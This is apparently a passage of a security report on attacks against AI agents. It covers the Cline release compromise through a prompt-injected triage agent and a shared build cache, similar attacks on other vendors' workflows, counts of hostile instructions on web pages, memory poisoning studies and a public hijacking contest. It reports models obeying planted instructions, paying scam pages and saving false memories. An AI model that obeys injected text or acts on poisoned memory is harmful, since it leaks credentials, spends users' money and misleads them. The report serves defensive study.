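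Cline removed the workflow on 9 February. This closed the route but did not cancel any credentials an attacker had already taken, so Cline also had to replace its publishing tokens, the secret strings that a registry accepts as proof of identity. It correctly replaced the tokens for the two registries that carried its code-editor extension. For npm, which carried its command-line program, someone deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Cline then checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens, but that page did not list the exposed token.

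The anonymous email of 10 February warned Cline that something had gone wrong. Cline replied the next day that all earlier tokens were invalid, and that it had audited every release since 21 December and found no unauthorised ones. The audit could show only that nobody had yet published a release with a stolen token, and on 17 February somebody did.

Staff would have caught the mistake if they had tried to use the exposed token and checked whether npm refused it. Cline now requires staff to verify revocation, either by testing it or by matching the token's fingerprint, which identifies the exact token. Unlike a retest of the agent, this check gives an incident team a definite answer.

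Teams also have to work out which credentials to replace beyond the agent's own. Khan notes that the sorting workflow directly exposed only one important secret, the key for Anthropic's service, because Cline had restricted the workflow's GitHub token. The publishing tokens belonged to a different workflow that the agent could reach indirectly. Replacing only the agent's credentials would have left all three publishing tokens in place.

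The order of repairs matters too, because a release job that still loads files altered by an attacker can leak the new token as easily as the old one. On 9 February Cline therefore also stopped its publishing jobs from loading shared files.

### How well the evidence connects the flaw to the release

Cline confirmed that the sorting workflow was vulnerable. Khan reports that Claude followed the planted instructions in every test on the copied project, but does not say how many tests there were. The hostile issue of 28 January survives in public archives, though its author's account no longer exists. Cline also confirmed that someone published the tampered release using an npm token that should no longer have worked.

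Nobody has published proof of the steps in between. Khan saw failures in the nightly release jobs that matched the traces of a tool for tampering with shared build files, which Khan had written and made public. Khan called the sorting workflow the most obvious way in, but said it was unclear whether the attacker had used it. Bargury is highly confident that whoever opened the January issue stole the credentials and later published the release. Cline described what an attacker could have done through the workflow, then said that a third party used the token.

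The dates support Bargury's reading. The hostile issue came first, then the strange failures, then a claim to hold working credentials, and finally a release made with one. But the same account had attacked a project of the software company New Relic a day earlier by a conventional method that involved no AI agent, so the person knew other ways into a build system. The log of commands that Claude ran on 28 January would be the most useful additional evidence, but neither Cline nor the two researchers have published it. The Hacker News (2026) wrote that the route Khan had described "is exactly what happened", but this evidence is not enough to confirm that.

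The motive is also uncertain. Bargury thinks the actor was probably hunting for bugs to report, since the New Relic project invited such attempts and the final release did so little damage. A team that found the same evidence in its own project could not rely on that explanation, and would have to treat every credential the actor could have reached as stolen while it investigated.

### How a bug report could reach the release system

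The attacker in this threat model can only supply text, but at Cline the agent that read the text could run any command. The company concluded that its setup was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

Cline allowed the agent's workflow to read the project's code and edit issues, but not to change the code, and ran it on a temporary machine. A reviewer looking at these limits might have expected, at worst, vandalised bug reports and a stolen key for Anthropic's service.

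The list omitted the cache, a store of files that GitHub keeps so that workflows don't have to download the same components every time. The sorting workflow and the nightly release workflow shared one cache, so a program running in the first could leave altered files that the second would later load while it had access to the publishing tokens. Neither workflow had to call the other, and the agent didn't need permission to publish.

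The tokens for Cline's nightly experimental releases were more valuable because they could also publish its normal releases. The two extension registries tied each token to the publisher, and npm tied its token to a package that both kinds of release used. Cline told Khan that requiring a maintainer's approval for production releases had reduced its exposure. But that approval was part of Cline's own workflow, and someone with the npm token could publish directly to the registry without it.

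To apply least privilege to an agent like this one, a reviewer has to check both the agent's own permissions and which other jobs read anything it can write to.

### Old weaknesses behind a new entrance

Cline and Khan agree that prompt injection, cache tampering and credential theft were all known techniques, and that the attack was dangerous because it combined them. Khan adds that an attacker previously had to contribute code, take over a maintainer's account or find a badly designed build job. With the agent in place, an attacker only had to write the title of a bug report.

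The attack on New Relic shows that this contrast is a little too sharp. The same account gave a branch (a named line of work on the code) a name that the build system executed as a command, so strangers could already use a text field to break in. New Relic's flaw can be fixed reliably by making the software treat the name purely as data, as with SQL injection. Cline's agent had no equivalent fix, but controls placed before and after an agent can work even if the model does whatever the attacker wants.

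One option is to limit who can start the agent. *GitInject* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents in real build systems, recommends a filter that lets only a project's members or owners do so. Outsiders could still open issues but could not start the agent on them. This would have removed much of the agent's benefit for Cline, which used it to answer strangers before a maintainer had time to look. A maintainer who started the agent on a hostile issue would also still expose it to the same text.

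Khan recommended taking away the agent's ability to run commands and edit files. The agent would lose little usefulness, because sorting reports mostly means choosing labels, and ordinary software can apply a label from a fixed list. An attacker who fully controlled an agent limited to choosing labels could do nothing worse than get a report filed in the wrong place. Cline has removed its AI sorting workflows and says that any successor will have read-only access and no shell.

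An agent without shell access can still cause commands to run if other software mishandles its output. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) describes a workflow in which a model's only task was to summarise an issue in one sentence. A later step inserted that sentence into a command, so a stranger who influenced the summary could influence the command. The same study found a comparable flaw in a Google workflow, which Google corrected. In both cases, the model's output was mishandled because of an ordinary programming error. Developers should treat a model's output as untrusted whenever its input is untrusted.

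The shared cache was the easiest part of the attack to block, and GitHub has since blocked it for every project. In June 2026, GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced that workflows outsiders can trigger may read the main shared cache but no longer write to it. This rule would have covered Cline's sorting workflow, and it applies whatever the model decides, though it will slow some projects slightly. Khan went further and advised that release jobs load nothing from a cache, because a trustworthy release is worth a few extra minutes.

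To protect its credentials, Cline moved to trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts a short-lived identity from an approved workflow instead of a permanent token. Plate's reading of the package records suggests that Cline had already set this up before the attack but had not disabled permanent tokens. The attacker could therefore still publish with one, which is why adding trusted publishing protects very little while the old tokens still work.

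Even trusted publishing can't help if an attacker controls the approved workflow. npm now offers staged publishing, which holds a new version until a person approves it with two-factor authentication. Unlike Cline's internal approval, this check happens at the registry, so a token stolen from the build system would not bypass it. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) reports that both protections remain optional and that projects have adopted them unevenly.

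Users have some protection of their own. Version 12 of npm no longer runs installation scripts by default, according to InfoQ, and that would have stopped Cline 2.3.0 from adding OpenClaw, but not malicious code inside Cline's program, which would run as soon as a developer started it. Waiting before installing new versions protects against both if somebody notices the attack in time. StepSecurity, which sells such a waiting period, sets it to two days by default, and GitHub's update service now waits three days. Cline's tampered release was available for eight hours. Waiting may also delay urgent security fixes.

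### The same attack without an agent

In May 2026 attackers compromised 42 packages from TanStack, a maker of popular JavaScript components. No AI agent was involved in the break-in, but InfoQ (2026) reports that developers mainly discussed the same kind of shared cache and a workflow setting that exposed it to outsiders. The damage spread to other companies, including Grafana Labs, which dates its own compromise to 11 May.

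TanStack had already adopted the main fix that Cline chose. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* notes that there was no long-lived npm token to steal and that every maintainer used two-factor authentication. The attackers published through the project's legitimate build system, so the malicious packages carried valid provenance, a signed record of where and from what source a package was built.

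StepSecurity detected Cline's tampered release after 14 minutes, partly because it had no provenance record. StepSecurity also noticed that a user account had published the release, while earlier ones had come from the automated system. If the attacker had published from inside the nightly workflow, both signs might have been missing. A provenance record can confirm which build system produced a package, but not whether someone tampered with the files that the system loaded.

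Cline would have needed to separate its release jobs from less trusted ones even without an AI agent, but the agent made the weakness much easier to reach. It also made the attack harder to reconstruct, because investigators need to know what the model read and which commands it ran, as well as what the build system did afterwards.

### Other projects with the same design

Cline was a small company that had missed several warnings, but larger AI developers have built similar systems. Security Arsenal's *Claude Code & Gemini CLI Prompt-Injection Attack* (2026) describes a demonstration by Novee Security at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. An outsider could run code on the build machines for Anthropic's and Google's coding agents by opening a single issue. The same technique could take over the agent's next scheduled run on OpenAI's project.

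Three months later, *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) described a longer route through OpenAI's project. The route began with a workflow that used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to suggest labels for new issues. It ended with control over what OpenAI could publish as the official Codex package on npm, which developers download millions of times a month. The two researchers had started working together about six months earlier, so they may have tested the cache step before GitHub restricted it in June.

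OpenAI had run its agent inside a sandbox, as the British NCSC recommends for higher-risk agents. Worty and Madder escaped it through a conventional weakness and then used the cache to reach the release system. The sandbox added a step for the attacker, but the project still needed a release process that did not rely on anything the labelling job could change.

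## Hostile instructions found on the public web

The attacks on Copilot and Cline show what a single email or bug report can do, but not how many people write such text or what most of them want. Mailboxes are private, so outsiders can't count hostile emails, but they can count hostile web pages because public archives hold copies of billions of pages. In 2026, several teams searched the web for instructions to AI systems.

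Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, made the most detailed count.

### Eight pages in a million

The team searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. This sample contained 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and found 27,860 matches. Many were harmless, because tutorials and security articles quote the same phrases. Two reviewers sorted the matches into groups, opened representative pages, and judged whether each text instructed a machine or only discussed such instructions. They classified 12,075 matches, fewer than half, as instructions to machines. These appeared on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts.

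About eight in every million pages contained hostile instructions. An agent opening pages at random would open about 124,000, on average, before finding one. But real agents choose pages according to their tasks, and the rate varies between sites. It was lower on the 10,000 most popular sites, but higher for job boards, shops and web hosting companies, even on some well-known sites.

The team also searched Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. The extra cases help describe the instructions but cannot show how common they are, because the team searched those services only for matches. Copying also inflates the totals. 54 templates account for 95% of the instructions, and a single template appears about once on each of 1,018 hosts. One operator or one piece of software could have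 produced all of those copies.

In other respects the count is too low, and Khodayari and colleagues present it as a lower bound. A phrase search misses disguised wording, many other languages, text inside images, and instructions shown only to visitors identified as AI agents. The choice of phrases also affects the finding that 99% of the instructions openly tell the model to replace its task. Most of the phrases on the search list were of that kind, so the list partly produced the result. A page that quietly exaggerated a product's merits, as the dealer did in his message to Maria, would probably not have matched.

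### What the writers wanted

In the Common Crawl data, site operators placed 81% of the instructions on their own sites. People who posted job adverts or other listings on someone else's platform wrote 18%, and commenters wrote 2%. An agent that ignored comment sections would therefore avoid very few of these instructions.

The reviewers inferred each writer's aim from the text. The counts below cover all three data sources and overlap because one instruction can have several aims.

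| Apparent aim | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect writing or personal information from reuse | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose visitors that are AI systems | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain private data | 13 | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, and protection and exposure as defensive, but these categories overlap. Nearly all the disruptive instructions are requests for junk, such as random numbers, and are aimed mainly at programs that copy websites in bulk. A site owner who feeds junk to such a program may well regard it as self-defence. Some job adverts contain instructions for AI systems to include a telltale phrase in any application they write. This protects the employer but works against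 an applicant whose agent obeys. Whether an instruction counts as malicious depends partly on whose interests the agent is supposed to serve.

Data theft, the aim of EchoLeak, is almost absent from the hostile instructions found on the public web. One likely reason is that someone who writes a public page doesn't know which agents will read it or what private data they can reach, whereas someone who emails a company's employee can make a good guess.

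About 87% of the instructions were invisible to a human visitor. Most of these were in places that browsers never display, such as HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an instruction then. That figure overstates how long instructions last, because it covers only pages that still had one in October 2025. When the team reopened the pages in January 2026, a third of the instructions in the main body of the pages were gone.

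### How often models obeyed

To find out whether the instructions worked, Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 different ones at random. They gave the page containing each one to 13 models, in four formats, and asked for a summary. The team checked all 5,200 answers by hand and found that the model had followed the planted instruction in 81 of them (1.6%).

The page's format strongly affected how often models obeyed the instructions. Models obeyed in 3.9% of the runs where they received the page as plain text, and the smallest models in 8%. With the page's HTML code the rate was 1.1%, probably because the code shows that a passage is hidden, while in plain text it looks like any other sentence on the page. With the server's complete response the rate fell to 0.2%, but developers could not treat that format as an easy defence because a quarter of those runs produced no usable answer, mainly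 due to input that was too long for the model.

Recognising an instruction did not always protect the model either. In six runs it warned about the planted text and obeyed it anyway.

These rates are for summarisation by models without tools. Only two of the 13 models were closed, and the better known, GPT-5.4, is no longer OpenAI's newest. The instructions were fixed text, not adapted to a particular model, and rates can be far higher when a skilled attacker adapts them.

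### A 32% rise from an unknown base

In *AI threats in the wild*, published in April 2026, Google compared several Common Crawl snapshots. Its researchers searched for known phrases, had the company's model Gemini judge the purpose of each match, and reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, requests to add helpful context to summaries, attempts to promote businesses, and attempts to keep AI agents away. They labelled instructions to steal data or destroy files as malicious, and detections in this category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

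Google did not publish the number of malicious instructions, so the 32% rise could be from 100 to 132 or from 100,000 to 132,000. It also did not say whether it had adjusted for the size of the snapshots, which range from two to three billion pages, so part of the rise could reflect a larger February snapshot. Two points in time are also weak evidence of a trend. The researchers thought the malicious examples were unsophisticated and mostly the work of individuals running experiments or playing pranks, though they expected both the number and the quality to grow.

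### Pages that ask agents for money

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes live web pages with more obviously criminal aims. Some contained instructions for agents to buy running shoes, make a donation or send somebody $5,000. Another, which Unit 42 first reported in December 2025, advertised a scam product and contained 24 separate attempts to make an AI system approve the advert. This was attempted judgement manipulation, because the target was a system that reads adverts and judges them. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on an advert checker in use.

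The team rated severity by what the instruction's writer intended, because it could rarely see the outcome. As a result, a line on a small website telling AI systems to delete their database received the top rating, "critical". Google considered a similar instruction to delete files unlikely to succeed.

In July, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reported two campaigns. One used a website that posed as software documentation. Its operators stuffed the page with search terms so it would rank highly, and hid instructions for agents to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. The page offered human visitors the same fake key. The researchers traced ten such sites to one GitHub account. One was the running-shoe page that Unit 42 had described four months earlier, so adding the two companies' findings together would count it twice.

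Zscaler then built an agent that could browse and pay, gave it no spending limit, and ran it with 26 models in a sandbox without real money. Four of the models paid: two older Llama models from Meta, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The report does not give the number of attempts per model, so the success rate per attempt is unknown.

The second campaign imitated a cryptocurrency service and told AI systems that the imitation was the official site. Two of the 26 models accepted this under some conditions, but none did when the researchers also supplied the real site.

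Zscaler measured these results in its own laboratory and identified no agent that had paid a scammer, although it describes them as "measurable real-world impact". The scammer's cryptocurrency account had received money, but in larger amounts than those requested on the page, and the researchers suspect that the money came from earlier scams.

The four organisations had different views of the web, and three of them have something to sell.

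| Source | What it could observe | What it sells |
|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | Archived pages and server responses, and models' answers in their own test | Nothing; they are academic and independent researchers |
| Google | Archived pages, with little social media | Gemini and other AI products |
| Unit 42 | Live pages that its company's monitoring picks up | Web filtering and protection for AI systems |
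| Zscaler | Live pages, and its own test agent | A cloud security service that detects such pages |

### Present, malicious, read and harmful

Accounts of these findings often confuse four quantities: the number of instructions on the web, the number that are malicious, the number that agents read, and the number that cause harm.

AI News (2026) claimed in its coverage of Google's research that web pages "are actively hijacking enterprise AI agents", but Google had counted text on archived pages and reported no hijacked agent. After Zscaler's report, the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, recorded unauthorised payments and financial losses. The OECD warns that such entries do not represent its official views, but anyone counting incidents from the monitor would count this one as harm.

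It is hardest to find out how many of the instructions agents read. About half of those collected by Khodayari and colleagues were in HTTP headers, which do not reach the model if an agent passes it only the text of a page. In *Prompt Injection Experiment*, a researcher planted harmless instructions on web pages and checked the server's log for visitors that carried them out. Programs identifying themselves as crawlers from OpenAI and Baidu made some of the requested visits, but none followed the instructions completely. The one identifying itself as OpenAI's sent back a placeholder that it was supposed to replace with its own name. A simple program that visits every web address it finds could make the same requests without a model following any instructions, so the log is better evidence that machines read the pages than that they obeyed the instructions.

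The companies that run agents can measure this much better, because they can record which pages an agent opened, what text reached the model and which tool calls followed.

An invented example shows how far apart the four quantities can be. Suppose that 10,000 pages contain instructions to AI systems and 200 of them are malicious. In a quiet month, agents read a malicious page 50 times. They obey 2% of the time, and in a quarter of those cases they pay $3. In the rest, the agent cannot pay or must ask first. The next month, a scammer gets one of the 200 pages to the top of the results for a popular search, and agents read it a million times.

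| | Quiet month | Month with one popular page |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with instructions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Malicious pages | 200 | 200 |
| Times agents read a malicious page | 50 | 1,000,000 |
| Times an agent obeys | 1 | 20,000 |
| Expected payments | 0.25 | 5,000 |
| Expected loss | $0.75 | $15,000 |

In the quiet month, a count of 10,000 pages goes with one payment every four months. In the other month there are thousands of payments, although nobody has added a page and the models are no easier to fool. If agents read malicious instructions *r* times, obey a share *f* of them, and cause harm in a share *h* of the cases where they obey, the expected number of harmful events is

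*r* × *f* × *h*

In the formula, the number of pages matters only through its effect on *r*, and a scammer can raise *r* much faster by promoting one page than by writing more.

An average value of *f* can also mislead. In Zscaler's test, most models refused to pay and a few did not. If a popular shopping agent ran on one of those few, its users might lose money on most visits to the scammer's page while users of other agents lost nothing. If an agent saves what it reads for later sessions, a single reading may also cause harm in those sessions.

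### What the counts add to a threat model

Laboratory tests assume an attack, so they cannot show how often attacks happen or why. Counts of hostile instructions on public web pages provide some of that evidence. They suggest that an agent browsing the open web is more likely to encounter instructions from a site owner who wants to spoil its output or promote a product than from a thief. A company whose agent only summarises pages should therefore worry mainly about bad summaries. If the agent can make payments, the company should set a spending limit in ordinary software. Payment scams are rare, but some people are already writing pages to exploit agents that have no such limit.

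The counts can't be used to estimate the risk of attacks on a chosen target. They would give Maria a rough idea of what her assistant might come across if it shopped for vegetables online, but they don't cover the dealer, who has picked her out and writes to her directly. Common Crawl contains no mailboxes or private documents, so none of these figures would include an email like the one in EchoLeak. A low count on the web is therefore no reason to relax the limits on an assistant that reads email.

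Some evidence about private channels comes from criminal forums. *Notes from Underground*, published by the email security company Proofpoint in July 2026, describes tools for sale on closed forums from about $150 a month. The tools produce emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions to AI systems. A calendar invitation can appear in the recipient's calendar before they accept it, so an assistant that summarises the day's meetings may read the hidden text without the recipient doing anything.

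An advert doesn't show that the product works, only that the seller expects buyers. Proofpoint itself doubts whether an agent would process the instruction in one of the PDF files, because of where the tool had put it. The company had not seen criminals use hidden text in email regularly or on a large scale. It also has a commercial interest in warning about the threat.

Proofpoint suspects that most criminals have not switched to attacking AI systems because deceiving people still works well. If so, the low numbers reflect what criminals find profitable more than how well agents resist attacks. The numbers could rise quickly once more agents can spend money or open confidential files, even if the models become no easier to mislead.

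## False entries in an agent's long-term memory

A hostile web page can influence an agent after leaving its context only if the agent has saved something from it. Many agents now keep notes between sessions about their users' preferences, past decisions and ways of doing a task. A false statement in those notes can affect the agent's decisions long afterwards. Security researchers call this memory poisoning.

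### How a note loses its source

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes several reasons an agent may save notes: someone asks it to, its standing instructions tell it to keep anything important, or its context is full and it has to summarise the session. Some agents also turn a finished task into a reusable procedure.

Agents also differ in how they retrieve notes. Hermes, an open-source agent, loads its notes at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves them only when the model runs a search. Dash and colleagues ran both with the same model. Once a false entry was in memory, it influenced a later session in 65% of cases with Hermes and 17% with OpenClaw.

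A note is usually a rewritten summary, and the rewriting can remove the source of a claim. "The user lives in Seattle" might come from the user or from a stranger's document, and the saved sentence would be the same. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 350 pairs of conversations that differed only in whether the user or some other source had made a claim. It combined seven ways of writing notes with seven models. On average, the note-writers left out 74% of the claims that the user hadn't made. They kept 8% with the right level of authority and 18% with more than the source justified, so about two thirds of the saved claims had gained authority. Claims gained authority in 48 of the 49 combinations, and the remaining one saved none of these claims.

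False entries can also arise without an attacker. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) found that two memory products turned a casual remark about a colleague's promotion into a confident, dated fact. When the promotion had since been reversed in a session the products did not process, an agent relying on the notes wrongly granted 11 of 16 access requests with one product and 12 of 16 with the other. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) conclude that the danger comes from the authority a note gains, not from malicious wording. Removing suspicious phrases therefore doesn't solve the problem.

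### A false travel provider

In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, a threat model from August 2026, security researcher Syed Hassan Faizan of the company Forcepoint follows one false fact over a month. In the example, a company's assistant reads a web page about travel disruption. Text hidden from human visitors names a fake company as the official provider for emergency bookings. The assistant's browser tool passes on the hidden text with the rest, and the assistant saves the claim as a useful fact. A month later, an employee's flight is cancelled, and the assistant recommends the fake company.

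By then the context contains what looks like a fact about the employer, and no hostile instruction. The assistant is meant to use saved facts to answer related questions, so nothing about its behaviour at that moment looks wrong.

Faizan argues for this sequence but does not demonstrate it on a real agent. The accompanying program contains no language model, and fixed rules make its "vulnerable" agent repeat the false fact. Faizan calls the example a concept, although Forcepoint's marketing page presents it under the heading "Working Exploits, Not Theory".

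Tests on real models show that the steps are plausible. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini saved false memories. In *Ask, Forget, Repair* (November 2026), Motwani gave six current models 60 sessions of simulated office work, with 150 false items per model in the documents they read. Without a defence, 93% of these items later led Llama 4 Maverick to take a wrong action, but only 2% did so with Claude Haiku 5.5. The models differed mainly in what they saved to memory. Haiku saved 6% of the false items, while Llama saved all of them.

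False items worked best when they supplied a detail the user had never given, as in the travel example. For the five models other than Haiku, these items succeeded in 44% to 100% of cases, compared with 20% to 82% for items that contradicted something the user had said. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) also found that, in agents that handle health records, existing legitimate memories greatly reduced attack success. A company could therefore lower the risk by recording its real travel provider in the assistant's memory before the assistant starts work.

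One false entry can also produce others. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) distinguish an entry that only persists from one that spreads. If an agent acts on a false entry and then saves a record of what it did, the new note repeats the falsehood even though it did not come from the original page. All five memory systems they tested were susceptible to poisoning.

### A confirmed flaw and a marketing technique

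Researchers at Cisco demonstrated memory poisoning in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent kept notes in files and loaded the first 200 lines into its system prompt, where the model gave them high authority. The user let the agent install a project's software components, and code in one of them replaced the notes for every project on the computer, with effects that survived restarts. When the researchers asked where to store a secret key, the agent recommended a source file that other developers would see, without any warning.

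In version 2.1.50, Anthropic stopped adding users' memories to the system prompt. It told Cisco that it fully trusts a computer's user and any script running under that user's account, and that users are responsible for checking what they install. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, Idan Habler, one of the researchers, named the attack MemoryTrap and called the change the right fix for the path they had found.

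Anthropic's position is partly reasonable, because malicious code running under a user's account can do great damage without altering an agent's memory. But bad advice from a familiar assistant may lead a developer to introduce new vulnerabilities long after the code has run.

Microsoft (2026) observed attempts at memory poisoning in everyday use. Over 60 days, its researchers found 50 different prompts from 31 companies in links sent by email. The companies had attached the prompts to buttons offering an AI summary of a page, and had included an instruction for the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. All 31 were real businesses, including some in health and finance and one that sold security products.

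Microsoft did not measure how often an assistant saved the request or later favoured the company. It reports that the effect varied between assistants and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The study is therefore good evidence that companies try this, but not that it works. If it does work, the victim may never find out, because a biased recommendation looks like any other.

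### Compared with malware that survives a restart

Microsoft compares these prompts to adware, software that stays on a computer and keeps showing advertisements. The comparison is useful because security teams already know how to look for persistent malware, but a false memory differs from malware in several ways.

| | Malware that survives a restart | False memory entry |
|---|---|---|
| What remains | A program, and usually a setting that starts it | A sentence among other saved notes |
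| What activates it | The computer starting or the user logging in | A task on a related subject |
| How investigators find it | Start-up settings, known malicious files and unusual behaviour | Reading the entries and checking where each came from |
| What removes it | Deleting the program and the setting | Deleting the entry and any notes based on it |

A false preference written in plain language has no fixed signature, the pattern in a file's contents that antivirus software can use to recognise a known malicious file. An attacker can word the preference in many ways, and the agent may reword it when saving it. The same sentence can also be false at one company and true at another, so examining the words alone cannot establish whether it is malicious.

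Dash and colleagues tested four detectors designed for prompt injection. The best caught 84% of the attacks that contained explicit commands or similar signs, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary information. In Motwani's test, a keyword filter made no difference to the results for any model. *MemPoison* (2026) found that defences that check entries when they are saved were much weaker against anything subtler than direct corruption.

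A false memory is in one respect easier to deal with than malware, because anyone can read it. An employee who knows the company's travel provider would recognise the false entry at once. MemoryTrap planted false notes and also changed the agent's settings, so deleting the notes would not have been enough.

### Recording sources and asking for approval

Faizan proposes that each entry should carry its source, its date and whether the user has confirmed it. Software would then compute a risk score, which would rise if the entry named an unfamiliar contact, contradicted an existing note or concerned a sensitive subject such as payments. The user would have to approve doubtful entries before the agent saved them. Faizan does not report testing this scheme with a real model.

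Motwani tested source labels in two ways. In one, the model could see the labels but was free to ignore them. In the other, ordinary software also stopped the agent from acting on an untrusted note until the user confirmed it. The figures are the share of false items that led to a wrong action.

| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
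| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

The differences between models may explain why earlier studies disagreed. Kwon found that an "unverified" tag was unreliable. Zhan and colleagues found that labels reduced unauthorised actions from 59 in 350 cases to none, but they had chosen a model that responded well to labels. A company that relies on labels alone would have to retest them whenever it changed models.

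Enforcement still depends on the person who confirms requests. Llama's remaining 5% came entirely from a simulated user who approved one in ten false requests. When that user approved half of them, the figure rose to 15%. Motwani did not test real users or attackers who adapt to the defence.

Even with no attacker, enforcement reduced the share of requests that the agents completed correctly without involving the user, from between 89% and 100%, depending on the model, to 86% for every model. Each legitimate fact from outside, such as a supplier's new bank account, required one exchange with the user before the agent could rely on it. The number of exchanges therefore grows with the number of new facts, not with the number of requests.

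Two other studies found almost no loss of performance, but neither included many facts of this kind. In the test by Zhan and colleagues, every task the agent was supposed to complete relied on something the user had said. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) tested a source check on conversations that the software treated as coming entirely from the user, so the check never blocked anything. Bhowmik also tested a filter in which a model judged each retrieved memory. The filter did not detectably change accuracy, but it withheld at least one memory from 15% of questions, and a reviewer who examined a sample of 50 removals found that the content justified only 2 of them.

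It is unclear whether the enforcement Motwani tested would have stopped any of the three main cases. It applies to actions such as paying an invoice, whereas Faizan's travel assistant only gives advice. It depends on attackers being unable to reach the memory store, which Cisco's code overwrote. It also treats the user's own messages as trusted, but clicking one of the buttons Microsoft found sends the company's request as if the user had written it. An assistant could partly address these gaps by showing the source of any saved fact behind a recommendation, and by asking the user before it saves a request that arrived through a link.

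### Separation, expiry and restoring an earlier state

Separate memories for separate tasks would keep a false note from a travel page out of decisions about invoices, but the agent may have to ask for the same information twice. Yang and colleagues built 31 sequences in which office, travel, banking and chat tasks share one memory, which tests the danger of sharing more than the benefit of separation. Claude Code already had separate notes for each project, but this did not help against code that could write to all of them.

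Motwani tested separating notes by trust instead of by task. When the software merged users' statements with untrusted notes on the same subject, the merged note was labelled untrusted, and cautious models kept asking questions the user had already answered. Gemini completed 70% of requests without help when notes were labelled but not separated, compared with 86% when the software enforced the labels and kept the two kinds of note apart.

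Expiry limits how long a false entry can stay in memory. Motwani's software deleted untrusted notes after 20 sessions, which also removed useful facts. Three models that previously had every detail they needed then lacked one in 1% to 4% of requests. Accurate information can also need an expiry date. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment arrangement valid until 30 June. If the agent's note omits the date, payment for a July invoice may go to an obsolete account.

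Restoring a copy of the memory from before the attack removes the false entry and everything based on it, but also everything the agent has legitimately learned since. Restoring it requires a reliable date for the first false entry, and Motwani cites a survey that lists such rollback as a gap in research. Removing only the affected notes preserves more of the legitimate ones. In Motwani's test, withdrawing the hostile documents removed every false item when the notes had source labels, but left 67% to 93% of the saved false items when they did not. Motwani did not count the legitimate notes lost. Chen and colleagues checked for such losses across 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model, and found that the agents removed the false content and kept all the required legitimate memories in 56% of poisoned cases.

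For important decisions, an agent can also check its memory against an independent record. Kwon gave an access-control agent a false note about a colleague's clearance and an official staff directory, and all three models tested made every decision correctly. The directory was accurate by design, so the result does not cover outdated records. The travel assistant could similarly check the company's list of approved providers when a flight is cancelled. Someone would have to maintain that list, and many of the preferences that make an agent's memory useful are not in any official record.

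## A public contest to hijack 13 models

Most of the experiments on web pages and agent memories used hostile text that researchers had written in advance, but a real attacker who fails with one message can write another. The security company Gray Swan tests agents against persistent attackers by running public contests with cash prizes. In March 2026 it published results from a three-week contest in which 464 participants made 271,588 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model.

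Gray Swan designed the contest with Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and two government bodies that test AI models: the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). An earlier experiment by those two bodies shows why a contest can find weaknesses that a standard test misses.

### From fixed attacks to open contests

AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks from researchers at ETH Zurich, is a common starting point for testing agents. The tasks are set in an office, travel booking, the messaging service Slack, or banking. The user asks for something legitimate, but the data the agent reads contains an instruction to do something else. The agent counts as hijacked if it completes the attacker's task. AgentDojo supplies standard attacks, so testers can give every model the same attack text.

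In January 2025 CAISI published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes an experiment on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. The strongest standard attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI's staff and testers from the British institute then developed new attacks on some of the office tasks and tried them on others they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which the testers had not used to develop them. The model is long out of date, but the experiment is still a useful warning because the 11% score had made the model look fairly safe.

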